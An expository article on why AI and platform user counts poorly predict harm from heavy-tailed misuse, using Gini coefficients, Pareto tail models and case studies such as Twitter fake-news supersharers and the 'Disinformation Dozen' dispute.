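# Why deployment size predicts harm poorly for heavy-tailed misuse

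## User numbers, misuse and concentrated harm

Deployment size is the number of people or accounts that use an AI system or online service in a given period. Companies usually report it as monthly active users, and some lawmakers and risk assessors treat it as a rough guide to how much harm a service can do. It may be a poor guide to deliberate harm, such as fraud, disinformation and sexual deepfakes (synthetic sexualised images or videos of real people, usually made without their consent). In these areas, a small share of users often accounts for much of the measured harm.

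In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg studied a panel of 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter during the 2020 presidential election. They found that 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the panel's links to fake-news sites. Without those 2,107 people, the panel would still have had 662,284 members, but four-fifths of the fake-news links would be gone. A regulator who knew only the panel's size could therefore have predicted very little about fake news. The regulator would also need to know how common such people are, and whether they are about as common on the next service.

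### Misuse, uplift and heavy tails

Misuse is harm that a user intentionally causes with the system. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes (the system causes harm without knowing it) and structural risks (harm arises from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault). Their definition also requires the user to act against the developer's wishes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally, without mentioning the developer. This broader definition fits sexual deepfakes better, because a developer may build an app specifically to make them, in which case its users are not acting against the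 developer's wishes.

Limiting the question to intended harm excludes some of the strongest cases for using user numbers to predict harm. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the European Commission's research service, consider a chatbot with a slight political or cultural bias. Millions of conversations with it may shift a society's views, even though each one barely affects the user. Such risks come from ordinary use and exist only because many people use the model. Röttger and colleagues argue that the dangers of a model's most advanced capabilities depend more on deliberate misuse. Some harm is hard to classify as intended or unintended. For example, nobody knows whether the heaviest sharers on Twitter meant to mislead or believed every link they posted.

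Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what they could do with other available tools. A forger who already makes convincing fakes with ordinary photo software gets little uplift from an image model, however often he uses it, but a novice may get a lot. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that a model's release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Both terms describe the difference a system makes, either to one person's abilities or to overall risk, and a count of users doesn't measure that difference.

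A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. Wealth is heavy-tailed because one billionaire in a crowd of a thousand may own more than everyone else combined, whereas the tallest person adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height. If harm per user were distributed like height, the number of users would give a decent estimate of total harm. But if it is distributed like wealth, the estimate depends on whether the users include one of the few who cause extreme harm.

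### Measuring concentration

Suppose ten people post 100 fraudulent adverts between them, as in the table. The numbers come from *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016), which uses them for crimes at ten places.

| Person | Adverts posted | Cumulative share of people | Cumulative share of adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 18 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 17 | 30% | 57% |
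| 4 | 12 | 40% | 69% |
| 5 | 11 | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 8 | 60% | 88% |
| 7 | 6 | 70% | 94% |
| 8 | 3 | 80% | 97% |
| 9 | 2 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A top share is the proportion of measured harm that traces to a stated fraction of users, starting with the most harmful. Here the top 10% share is 22% and the top 20% share is 40%. The Twitter result instead gives the smallest group of users that posted 80% of the links. Studies are hard to compare because researchers choose different cut-offs.

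The Lorenz curve does away with the choice. It plots the last two columns of the table against each other, so that every point on it is a top share. Had each person posted ten adverts, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The more a few people dominate, the further it bulges above that line. (Economists usually rank people from the smallest value upwards, and their curves sag below the diagonal. The information is the same.)

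The Gini coefficient boils the curve down to one number: the area between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the whole area on that side of the diagonal. For calculation there is a shortcut:

G = (1/n) × (2 × Σ i·yᵢ − n − 1)

Here n is the number of people, yᵢ is one person's share of the adverts, and i is that person's rank, counting up from 1 for the person who posted least. In the example, the sum of rank times share is 7.46, so G = (14.92 − 11) / 10 = 0.392. G is 0 when everyone posts the same number of adverts. If one person posted all 100, G would be 0.90, the maximum for ten people. This maximum approaches 1 as the group gets larger.

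If the same group had a heavy tail, one person might post 91 adverts and the other nine one each. There would still be ten people and 100 adverts, but the top 10% share would rise from 22% to 91% and the Gini coefficient from 0.39 to 0.81.

Rare events look concentrated even when they are spread as evenly as possible. If there are five frauds among ten people, at least five people must have committed none, so the Gini coefficient is at least 0.5. The effect grows with the size of the service. If 100 of a million users each commit one fraud, 0.008% of users account for 80% of the frauds. Bernasco and Steenbeek correct for this by comparing the data with the most even spread possible. In The Hague, assault looked more concentrated across street segments than breaking and entering, with a Gini coefficient of 0.86 against 0.73. But there were only 7,135 assaults across 14,375 segments, and after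 the correction the figure for assault fell to 0.72.

The Twitter concentration is not an accident of this kind. The average heavy sharer posted 2.8 fake-news links a day. Over four months, that comes to roughly 700,000 links for the group, more than one per panel member.

### What counts as a user

All these measures depend on what counts as one user. The Twitter panel consisted of people whom the researchers had matched to voter records, but few other counts correspond so closely to individual people.

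The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly "active recipients". According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a recipient may be an individual or a legal entity. Someone who scrolls past a listing counts, even without an account or a purchase, as do the trader who posted it and the company that advertises beside it. Platforms may exclude bots if they can detect them, and should avoid counting anyone twice where possible, though the law does not authorise them to track people for that purpose. A visitor who views one page and a firm that places ten thousand fraudulent adverts therefore each add one to the total.

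Accounts are an even worse unit when criminals hold them in bulk. In the US Department of Justice indictment *United States of America against Chen Zhi* (2025), prosecutors allege that a Cambodian conglomerate ran at least ten compounds where trafficked workers carried out investment scams, and that victims of its schemes lost billions of dollars. Documents that the defendant allegedly kept describe two facilities where 1,250 phones controlled 76,000 accounts on a single social media platform. Those accounts could be counted as one user, as 76,000 users, or as many users as there were workers at the phones.

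Whether we count accounts or organisations changes the measured concentration as well as the number of users. Suppose a platform has a million accounts and all its fraud comes from those 76,000, in equal parts. The top 1% of accounts (10,000) then commit about 13% of the fraud, even though a single organisation commits all of it. Studies that treat each account as a separate user tend to understate concentration wherever the worst offenders run many accounts.

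Business customers cause the opposite problem. Many companies use an AI model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and one such customer may run an app with thousands of users. Röttger and colleagues conclude that counting API customers understates how many people use a model, sometimes by a lot, and that the size of the gap is hard to establish. They propose that whoever runs the app also report how many users it has. API access also makes misuse harder to attribute, because a model developer who traces a fraud to a business customer may have found a blameless company with one bad user among thousands.

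Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that hosts such a model can count its own customers, but nobody can count the people who run a copy on their own machines. Röttger and colleagues reject using downloads, "likes" and similar public figures to estimate users because they are too remote from actual use. They also leave private use out of their proposed count, reasoning that it would add too few people to matter. That is sensible for a head count in the millions, but for misuse, a few people on private machines that no company can monitor could matter a great deal.

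Most counts of AI users also leave out the victims of misuse. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They exclude people who only come across its output, since otherwise almost every internet user would qualify. This leaves out people who receive machine-written scam messages and people whose faces appear in deepfakes. On social platforms, the users are also the audience, so a larger platform gives each misuser more people to deceive. A social platform's user count should therefore predict harm better than an image generator's.

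### Concentration within a service and differences between services

Even if a few users do most of the harm on a service, user numbers may still predict which service does more harm. Showing that they don't requires further evidence.

If one user in a thousand commits fraud and each fraudster steals 5,000 dollars on average, losses come to 5 million dollars on a service with one million users and 50 million on a service with ten million. User numbers therefore predict both the ranking and the ratio of losses exactly, even though fraud is extremely concentrated, with 0.1% of users responsible for all of it on each service.

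Measures of concentration cannot show how much harm there is, because they discard the total. Bernasco and Steenbeek note that the Gini coefficient does not account for the overall level of crime or the number of places. If every entry in the table of adverts were multiplied by fifty, the coefficient would stay at 0.392, although fifty times as many people would be exposed to fraud.

User numbers can also mislead when harm is spread evenly across users. An app that only makes sexual deepfakes, with 20,000 users who each make five, would produce 100,000 deepfakes, and the Gini coefficient for deepfakes per user would be zero. A note-taking app with 20 million users may produce none.

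User numbers fail to predict which of two services has more harm only if the fraction of users who misuse each service, or the harm each misuser does, differs enough to outweigh the difference in size. A service with 500 million users is ten thousand times larger than one with 50,000, so its harm per user would have to be ten thousand times lower for the totals to match. Between services of similar size, a small difference in harm per user is enough. Concentration makes failure more likely, because when a handful of people do most of the harm, one gang's move from one service to another can reverse their ranking while barely changing either user count.

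The two claims also need different evidence. Records from a single service can show that a few users cause most of its harm, but testing whether user numbers predict harm requires harm totals from many services of different sizes, all measured in the same way.

### Activity and harm

Such totals are scarce, partly because most studies measure activity (links posted, requests sent to a model, accounts banned) rather than harm (people deceived, money lost, victims depicted). Baribi-Bartov and colleagues, for example, count links and followers but leave the effect on those followers' attitudes and behaviour to future research.

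Harm may be less concentrated than activity. Someone who posts a thousand links to the same followers has probably not done a thousand times the damage of someone who posts one, because much of the audience has already seen similar links. In fraud, the least active person can cause the largest losses. In the example of the ten people, the one who posted 22 adverts may have fooled nobody, while the one who posted a single advert may have emptied a pensioner's savings account. With deepfakes, the harm depends on the victims, and a count of images doesn't show whether 500 images depict one person or 500 different people.

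Criminologists have met the same difficulty and sometimes measure both the number of crimes and the harm they cause. In *Crime count and crime harm in a post-socialist city*, Šimon and Jíchová (2022) mapped crimes by street segment, first by number and then by harm, using the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which gives serious offences more weight. Both were less concentrated than they had expected from theory. The two measures happened to agree in that city, but the researchers could only learn this because they had an accepted scale of seriousness and police records to apply it to.

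Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited. Activity is easier to count than harm because a company's servers log every request, whereas a fraud enters the statistics only after a victim notices and reports it.

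## What statistics says about users and total harm

Suppose every service draws its users at random from the same population, in which most people do no harm and a few do a great deal. If the average harm per user is μ, a service with N users has an expected total harm of N × μ. As long as μ is finite, a service with more users therefore has a higher expected harm, no matter how few users cause it.

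Actual harm can differ from expected harm by chance, and heavy tails widen the gap. Services can also attract different kinds of people, and then no single μ fits every service. These differences between services disrupt the ranking much more than chance, which has surprisingly little effect.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, the economist who noticed that 20% of Italy's population owned 80% of its land. Applied to misuse, it covers people who each do at least some minimum harm m. The fraction of them who do more than x is

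P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. Suppose m is $1,000 and α is 1.1. Then about 8% of fraudsters steal more than $10,000, 0.6% steal more than $100,000, and 0.05% steal more than $1 million. Each tenfold increase in the amount makes such people about 13 times rarer. If α were 3, each tenfold increase would make them 1,000 times rarer, and only one fraudster in a billion would pass $1 million.

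For α above 1, the average harm per misuser is αm/(α − 1), which grows without limit as α falls towards 1. The top share also has a simple formula, which Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive in two steps. The person at the edge of the top fraction q does harm of m × q^(−1/α). Adding up all the harm done by people above that level, and dividing by the total, gives

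top share = q^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail exponent α | Average harm per misuser | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11m | 86% | 66% |
| 1.2 | 6m | 76% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 3m | 58% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.5m | 34% | 5% |

Pareto's 80/20 split is therefore not a general law of heavy tails. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out that only one value of the exponent produces it. At that value, about 1.16, the top 1% hold 53% of the total.

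The formula describes inequality among misusers, but most published top shares cover all users, including the harmless ones. If 0.3% of a service's users post scams and each posts the same number, the top 0.3% of users account for every scam, even though the distribution among scammers has no tail. Working out α from such a figure therefore also requires the misuse rate r, the fraction of users who misuse the service. The top fraction p of all users, where p is smaller than r, causes (p/r)^(1 − 1/α) of the harm. For example, if the misuse rate is 1% and α is 1.1, the top 0.01% of users cause 66% of the harm.

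### How far chance can move the total

When the harm per misuser has a finite variance (α above 2 for a Pareto distribution), the typical gap between actual and expected total harm grows as the square root of N, while the expected total grows as N. A service with a thousand times as many users therefore has a gap about 32 times smaller relative to its expected total. This is why an insurer with many small policies can forecast its claims closely.

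When the tail exponent α is between 1 and 2, harm per user has a finite mean but infinite variance, and random variation averages out much more slowly. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) sets out the mathematics for sums of independent random quantities. With N users, the typical gap between actual and expected total harm grows as N^(1/α), so relative to the total it shrinks only as N^(1/α − 1). A thousandfold increase in users cuts this relative gap by a factor of 10 at α = 1.5, but only 1.9 at α = 1.1.

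The reason is the single worst misuser. The worst of N misusers typically does an amount of harm that only one in N would exceed. Setting (m/x)^α equal to 1/N puts that harm at about m × N^(1/α). Among a million misusers with α at 3, the worst does about 0.007% of the expected total harm and hardly affects it. With α at 1.1, the share is about 2.6%, so the total depends noticeably on whether that one person is among them.

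*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) uses the same reasoning to explain why economies fluctuate even though they contain millions of firms. If a million firms were the same size and each one's output varied independently by 12% a year, national output would vary by only 0.012%. But firm sizes have a tail exponent close to 1. Using the 2008 sales of US firms, Gabaix calculates that independent variation among firms would make national output vary by 0.63%, about fifty times as much.

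Low exponents also skew the total harm. Most groups of misusers include no extreme case and cause less harm than expected, while an occasional group causes far more. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) gives the constants needed to calculate the size of this effect. If many services each had 1,000 misusers with α at 1.1, half of them would see less than about 55% of the expected harm, and roughly one in forty would see more than double. With a million misusers each, the median would rise to about 76% of the expected harm. Someone examining a handful of services will therefore usually find less harm than the long-run average.

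Even so, user numbers are a good guide to which service has more harm. If one service has 1,000 such misusers and another has 10,000, the smaller service would have more harm only if one of its misusers did more than ten times as much as the other 999 combined. That happens in about one comparison in 200.

These figures assume that misusers act independently, which criminals often don't. If the 1,000 fraudsters work for ten gangs, and each gang gives its members the same scripts and lists of victims, a script that works will work for about a hundred people at once. Clusel and Bertin describe a physicist's rule of thumb for such cases, which is to estimate how many effectively independent quantities the sum contains. Here the number would be closer to ten than to 1,000. This makes the total much less predictable, although its expected value is still proportional to the number of users.

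### Tail exponents below 1

When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the rule that expected harm equals N × μ is meaningless. Any real set of cases still has a finite average, but *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* explains that this average is no guide to the average of the next set, because occasionally a set contains a case large enough to outweigh all the others.

When α is below 1, the harm done by the worst misuser and the total harm both grow as N^(1/α), faster than the number of misusers. If α is two-thirds, a service with ten times as many users typically has about 32 times as much harm. User numbers therefore understate the difference in harm between a large service and a small one, which is a reason to pay more attention to size.

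Real harms have an upper limit, so their true mean is finite even when the fitted tail implies an infinite one. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines wars of the past two thousand years and estimates a tail exponent of about 0.67 for deaths per war. That implies an infinite mean, although no war can kill more people than are alive. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) presents a general method for such cases. It uses a logarithm to stretch the scale until the upper limit lies at infinity, fits the tail there, and converts the result back. With this method, Cirillo and Taleb calculate a mean for wars that is 1.6 to 7.5 times the average of the recorded wars, depending on the cut-off. The historical average is too low because the record doesn't yet contain the worst wars that could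 happen.

Fraud has a limit too, since nobody can steal more than the victims own or can borrow. Suppose the smallest fraud is $1,000, the largest possible is $10 billion, and α is two-thirds. The worst fraudster would typically reach the limit once a service had about 46,000 fraudsters. Typical losses would grow faster than the number of users until roughly that point, then move back towards growing in proportion to it.

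If one service has ten times as many misusers as another, and all come from the same population, the larger service will usually have more total harm. This is true even with the most extreme concentration, when the single worst misuser across both services does more harm than everyone else combined. That person is equally likely to be any of the misusers, so size ranks the two services correctly ten times out of eleven, or about 91% of the time.

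### Estimating the exponent from few cases

The value of α makes a large difference to these results, and it is hard to measure. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend estimating it with the formula

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m)

where n is the number of misusers who did at least harm m, and xᵢ is the harm done by each. (Clauset and colleagues use α for a number that is higher by one, so readers who compare exponents across papers need to check which convention each follows.) The standard error is about α̂/√n. With 50 cases and an estimate of 1.1, that comes to 0.16. One standard error lower, the mean is infinite. One standard error higher, the top 1% do 39% of the harm, where the estimate itself implies 66%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05, which is about what it takes to tell 1.1 apart from 1, requires nearly 500 cases.

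Clauset and colleagues treat 50 cases as a rough minimum for estimating the exponent when the starting point of the tail is known. The starting point is usually unknown, because few real quantities follow the Pareto formula over their whole range. In tests on artificial data, Clauset's team needed about 1,000 cases in the tail alone to locate it reliably. They also generated samples from a Pareto distribution, a log-normal (one whose logarithms follow a bell curve) and an exponential, which has a thin tail. With 100 cases or fewer, they could not tell the three apart using their test. Curves that fit the recorded cases equally well can imply very different odds for a case larger than any on record.

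Researchers disagree over whether the death tolls of epidemics have a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied major epidemics over about 2,500 years, concluded that their death tolls are extremely fat-tailed, and warned against basing decisions on averages. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, could explain the death tolls equally well. Simulated log-normal data reproduced the patterns that had looked like signs of an infinite mean. Corral's estimate of α was 0.34 for epidemics with more than about 33,000 deaths, but it kept rising as the cut-off rose, as it would with a log-normal distribution. Neither side disputes that a few epidemics caused most of the deaths, but 72 cases are too few to settle whether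 the mean is finite.

The estimate for wars is more robust. It uses 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths each. Cirillo and Taleb repeated the estimate 100,000 times, randomly deleting up to a tenth of the conflicts each time, and more than 99% of the trials still pointed to an infinite mean. Records of misuse probably omit more of the most serious cases than records of wars do, because historians seldom overlook a war that killed a million people, while the most skilled fraudsters may be the ones no service ever catches.

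Top shares measured directly from heavy-tailed data tend to be too low, because most samples miss the rarest and largest values. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with α at 1.1, where the true share of the top 1% is 66%. Samples of 1,000 gave 41% on average, and even samples of 100 million gave only 61%. Because the bias shrinks as samples grow, larger studies will tend to show more concentration than smaller ones, and a growing service will appear to become more concentrated even if its new users are just like the old ones. For the same reason, pooled data from several services will tend to show higher concentration than the average of their separate figures.

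### Differences between services

So far every service has drawn on the same population. To drop that assumption, it helps to split expected harm into three factors:

expected harm = users × misuse rate × harm per misuser

Quantitative models of cyber risk multiply similar factors. The equation is true by definition, so the useful question is how much each factor varies between services.

In an invented example, a general-purpose assistant has 500 million users, and one in a million commits fraud, stealing $10,000 on average. Those 500 fraudsters steal $5 million in total. A small voice-cloning tool has 200,000 users, and one in a hundred commits fraud, stealing $50,000 on average. Those 2,000 fraudsters steal $100 million. The assistant has 2,500 times as many users but one-twentieth of the losses, because losses average one cent per user for the assistant and $500 per user for the voice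 tool.

How often such reversals happen depends on the spread of the three factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log harm = log users + log misuse rate + log harm per misuser

If the three terms vary independently across services, each with the same variance v, then the variance of log harm is 3v. User numbers contribute v of this, so deployment size explains a third of the variation in log harm.

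If size and misuse rate are correlated, the result changes. With a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, the variance of log harm becomes (3 + 2ρ)v, and its covariance with log users becomes (1 + ρ)v. The fraction of the variation that size explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances:

fraction explained = (1 + ρ)² / (3 + 2ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, this comes to 0.25/2, or one-eighth. With ρ at +0.5, it is 2.25/4, or 56%.

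To see what a third means in practice, suppose that a service one standard deviation above the average has ten times the typical value on each factor, and that the logarithms follow bell curves. A prediction of a service's harm from its user count alone will then be off by more than a factor of about 26, in either direction, about a third of the time. If one service has ten times as many users as another, it has more harm in 69% of cases, or 61% if the correlation is −0.5. Under the Pareto model with α at 1.1 and the same population for both services, the figure was above 99%. User numbers are therefore a poor predictor much more because of variation between services than because of concentration within them.

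These fractions also depend on which services are compared. From hobby projects to global platforms, user numbers may vary far more than the other two factors. If the three factors are independent and the standard deviation of log users is twice that of each of the others, size explains two-thirds of the variation. But among services of similar size, whose user counts typically differ from the average by a factor of two, it explains about 4%. A user count can therefore help distinguish a giant from a start-up but be almost useless for comparing two similar-sized services on either side of a threshold.

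### Where misusers choose to go

The correlation between deployment size and misuse rate depends largely on how misusers choose their tools, and there are good reasons to think it could be positive or negative.

The correlation between a service's number of users and the share who are misusers would be negative if misusers look for weak safeguards and small services have weaker ones. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford a team to detect fraud, and it has more to lose from a scandal. When it bans people, some move to smaller competitors that check less. Some small services may also exist mainly for misuse, so that almost everyone who signs up is a misuser.

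Growth can produce a negative correlation between the number of users and the misuse rate even if no one switches tools. Suppose a voice-cloning tool comes pre-installed on a new phone and its users rise from 200,000 to two million. Criminals who wanted such a tool had probably found it already. If the number of fraudsters stays at 2,000, the misuse rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, but total losses don't change.

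Someone who spreads disinformation needs an audience, and a romance fraudster needs lonely people to write to, so both have reason to prefer a large platform, where each can also do more harm. The most capable AI models may attract misusers for the same reason they attract everyone else. If capable models are also the popular ones, the misuse rate will rise with deployment size.

Large-scale data on this are rare, and the closest evidence comes from web hosting. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017) counted phishing sites, which imitate a bank or other trusted organisation to steal passwords, at 45,358 hosting providers in 2015. More than half the providers had none, and the worst had 11,455. The paper then tested how well the providers' size and type of business explained the counts.

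The result depended heavily on how Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues measured a provider's size. The number of internet addresses assigned to a provider explained only 22% of the variation in phishing sites, and a provider with ten times as many addresses had about 3.3 times as many phishing sites. Many of the companies with the most addresses were broadband firms that hosted few websites. Adding the number of addresses that hosted sites and the number of domain names raised the explained variation to 83%, and adding the share of sites on shared servers raised it to 84%. In that full model, a provider ten times as large on all three measures of size had about 7.7 times as many phishing sites, which is not far from proportional.

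This is strong evidence that the right measure of size predicts harm. An app's count of monthly users may resemble the count of assigned addresses more than the count of hosted sites, because it includes many people who never use the feature that criminals want.

Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues also compared 105 pairs of providers matched on size and type of business. Providers had more phishing if they hosted more popular websites or if more of their customers used common website software such as WordPress, and less if they charged higher prices. These and a few other characteristics explained 77% of the remaining variation. The link with popular websites is what one would expect if attackers seek out valuable targets. The link with price fits the researchers' guess that cheap providers have less money for security and more vulnerable customers.

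Hosting differs from AI services, however, because most phishing sites sit on hacked accounts. The customers involved are therefore mainly victims, and more customers mean more accounts to break into. In this respect hosting is more like a social platform than an image generator, whose victims are often not users.

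## Records of who shares disinformation

The 2020 Twitter study repeated an earlier method of matching accounts to US voter records. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) used this method to build a panel of 16,442 people who were active on Twitter between August and early December 2016. The panel was similar to a representative survey of voters on Twitter in age, gender, race and politics.

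Grinberg and colleagues classified the publishers of the stories these people posted rather than checking each story. They counted a website as a fake-news source if it looked like a news outlet but lacked the editorial processes that keep news accurate. The panel's feeds contained links to 300 such sites. Of these, 171 published almost nothing but fabrications and 64 spread falsehoods because of a clearly flawed editorial process. The researchers were less sure about the other 65.

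About 16 people, or 0.1% of the panel, posted 79.8% of the links to these sites. With so few people, one more or one fewer could have changed the result noticeably. Most of the panel posted no such links. About 3,800 members shared political links of any kind, and 6% of them, or roughly 230 people, shared at least one from a fake-news source.

Grinberg and colleagues measured exposure separately, by sampling the tweets of the accounts that each panel member followed. About 1% of the panel received 80% of the potential exposures to fake-news sources. That group was still small, but it was ten times as large as the group that did most of the sharing. Members outside the heaviest sharers and receivers had an average of 204 potential exposures in the last month of the campaign, or about ten actual exposures if people see one in twenty of the tweets in their feeds.

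### The supersharers of 2020

Sixteen people are too few to study as a group. The 2020 panel had 664,391 voters, forty times more than the earlier one, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found 2,107 "supersharers" in it, their name for the people who posted 80% of the fake-news links. Sharing of political news from other sources was less concentrated, with 11,199 people, or 1.7% of the panel, accounting for 80% of it.

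Fake-news sharing was less concentrated in the larger 2020 sample than in the 2016 panel, although larger samples usually show more concentration. In 2020, 0.3% of people shared 80% of the fake-news links, compared with 0.1% in 2016. The difference may be due to chance, since so few people produced the 2016 figure. Twitter may also have changed, and the 2020 study used a longer list of fake-news sources. The overall rate was similar, with fake-news sources supplying 6.7% of the political links that the panel shared in 2016 and 7.0% on an average day in 2020. If the rate on one platform is this steady, growth in its user numbers may be a reasonable guide to growth in its fake news, however few people post it. This reasoning does not extend to comparisons between Twitter and other platforms.

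A link to a fake-news source doesn't always lead to a false story. In *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) looked up the main claims behind 50 randomly chosen links to fake-news sources and found that fact-checkers had already debunked 17 of them, compared with one of 50 for links to other sources. Fact-checkers don't check every false story, so the true share of false stories is probably higher than 34%, but some of what the supersharers posted must have been true.

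The supersharers had a real audience. Among panel members whose connections the researchers could retrieve, 5.2% followed at least one of them. For the average follower, supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available from the accounts that person followed, and for 11.3% of followers they were the only source. But even among the tenth of the panel with the most fake news in their feeds, 78% followed no supersharer from the panel. (The panel covers only about 3% of adult American Twitter users, so many of them probably followed supersharers outside it.)

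Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the heaviest sharers in 2016 were "cyborgs", accounts that a person runs with some automation. The 2020 data suggest that supersharers mostly retweeted by hand. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues read the tweets of accounts that a bot-detection tool had rated as probably automated, and found that at most 7.1% of the supersharers looked like bots. Supersharers also did not post at more unusual hours than other people or use scheduling apps more often. Retweets made up 74.7% of the average supersharer's tweets, and original tweets only about 6%. Their average age was 58, and 59% were women.

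### What removing or slowing a few people would do

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used the same data for a rough test of how much a platform's fake news depends on these few people. They identified 1,639 supersharers from August 2020 data alone, then estimated the effect of suspending them. From September to November, the panel's fake-news links would have fallen by 66.8%, and Twitter would have lost 0.25% of the panel's members. Two platforms with almost identical user counts could therefore differ threefold in fake news if only one of them bans its worst offenders.

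The estimate assumes that banned users don't open new accounts and that nobody takes their place, so the real effect would probably be smaller. Still, supersharers are persistent. Of the 1,639 people identified in August, 1,421 were also among the 2,107 identified for the whole period, so a month of someone's posts is a good guide to the next three. Twitter suspended 23% of the supersharers, mostly in January 2021, after the election.

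A limit on retweets would be gentler but less precise. A cap of 50 retweets a day would have removed 42.4% of the supersharers' fake-news tweets and 45.6% of their other tweets. It would have affected fewer than 1% of the panel, but nearly half of the people who share the most political news from ordinary sources. A cap of 200 a day would have removed only 12.5% of the supersharers' fake-news tweets. Grinberg and colleagues simulated a narrower rule for 2016, a maximum of 20 political links a day. In the simulation, it cut content from fake-news sources by 32% and affected only 1% of what people other than supersharers posted.

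### What tail exponent would fit?

The top-share formula turns the 2020 result into a tail exponent. With q equal to 2,107/664,391, or 0.00317, and a top share of 0.8:

1 − 1/α = ln 0.8 / ln 0.00317 = 0.0388

so α is about 1.04. Taken literally, this is an extraordinarily heavy tail, in which the average person does 26 times as much harm as the minimum.

This calculation is only an illustration, because the formula applies only to people who do some harm, and most of the panel shared no fake news. Besides the supersharers, 10,464 people posted at least three fake-news links. That makes 12,571 active sharers in total, and the supersharers are the top 17% of them. If this group posted all the links, the same formula gives an α of 1.14, and the average falls from 26 times the minimum to 8 times.

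Even the 1.14 estimate comes from a single point on the Lorenz curve, and many other distributions pass through that point. A Pareto tail also has no upper limit, whereas a person can retweet only so many times a day by hand. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that sharing was very unequal even among people who shared fake news repeatedly.

### The "Disinformation Dozen"

A more famous figure on concentration comes from *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and Anti-Vax Watch. The report traced up to 65% of the anti-vaccine content on major social networks to twelve individuals or organisations. It based this claim on a sample of content posted or shared about 812,000 times on Facebook and Twitter in February and March 2021.

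The Facebook and Twitter halves of that sample gave very different results. For Facebook, CCDH collected 483 pieces of content from 30 anti-vaccine groups and used one of the company's own tools to count how often they had been shared anywhere on the site. Of the 689,000 shares, 73% were of material that featured the twelve or came from their websites. For Twitter, CCDH searched for anti-vaccine keywords and phrases, and 17% of the 123,000 tweets it found featured the twelve. The 65% figure is close to the Facebook result because 85% of the combined shares and tweets came from Facebook. Weighting the two platforms equally would give 45%.

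CCDH also attributed shares differently from the voter studies. If a stranger shared an article from one of the twelve's websites, CCDH attributed the share to the website's owner, whereas Baribi-Bartov and colleagues would have attributed it to the stranger. Both approaches are reasonable, but they identify different people. *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior* (2026) compares several ways of ranking accounts and finds that the top accounts mostly belong to people whose original posts repeatedly go viral. The supersharers of 2020, who wrote very little themselves, are closer to what that paper calls amplifiers.

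Facebook rejected the claim. In *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, Bickert (2021), the company's vice president for content policy, objected that 483 items from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members, could not represent hundreds of millions of posts about vaccines. Bickert added that the twelve accounted for only about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook.

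CCDH's chief executive replied within hours in *Fact-Checking Facebook’s Latest Disinformation Campaign* (Ahmed, 2021). He pointed out that Facebook's figure was a share of views of all vaccine content, including official health advice, while CCDH had looked only at anti-vaccine content. He also argued that Facebook's figure left out other people's posts of material the twelve had created.

Both figures could be accurate. If anti-vaccine content received 1% of all vaccine-related views, the twelve's 0.05% would be 5% of anti-vaccine views. For their share to be 73%, anti-vaccine content would need to have received just 0.07% of all vaccine-related views. Facebook could have settled the question by publishing how many views anti-vaccine content received, which Ahmed repeatedly asked it to do.

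Bickert's criticism of the sample is fair. The movement's leaders are likely to be most popular in groups devoted to opposing vaccines, and CCDH had chosen the twelve beforehand for their large followings, high output or rapid growth. The figure therefore describes what circulated among committed opponents of vaccination. Later writers have often left out that qualification. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, repeats the 65% as the twelve's share of COVID-19 misinformation in general.

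### Sharing is not the same as harm

All these figures count posts, shares or views, and none of them shows that anyone changed their mind.

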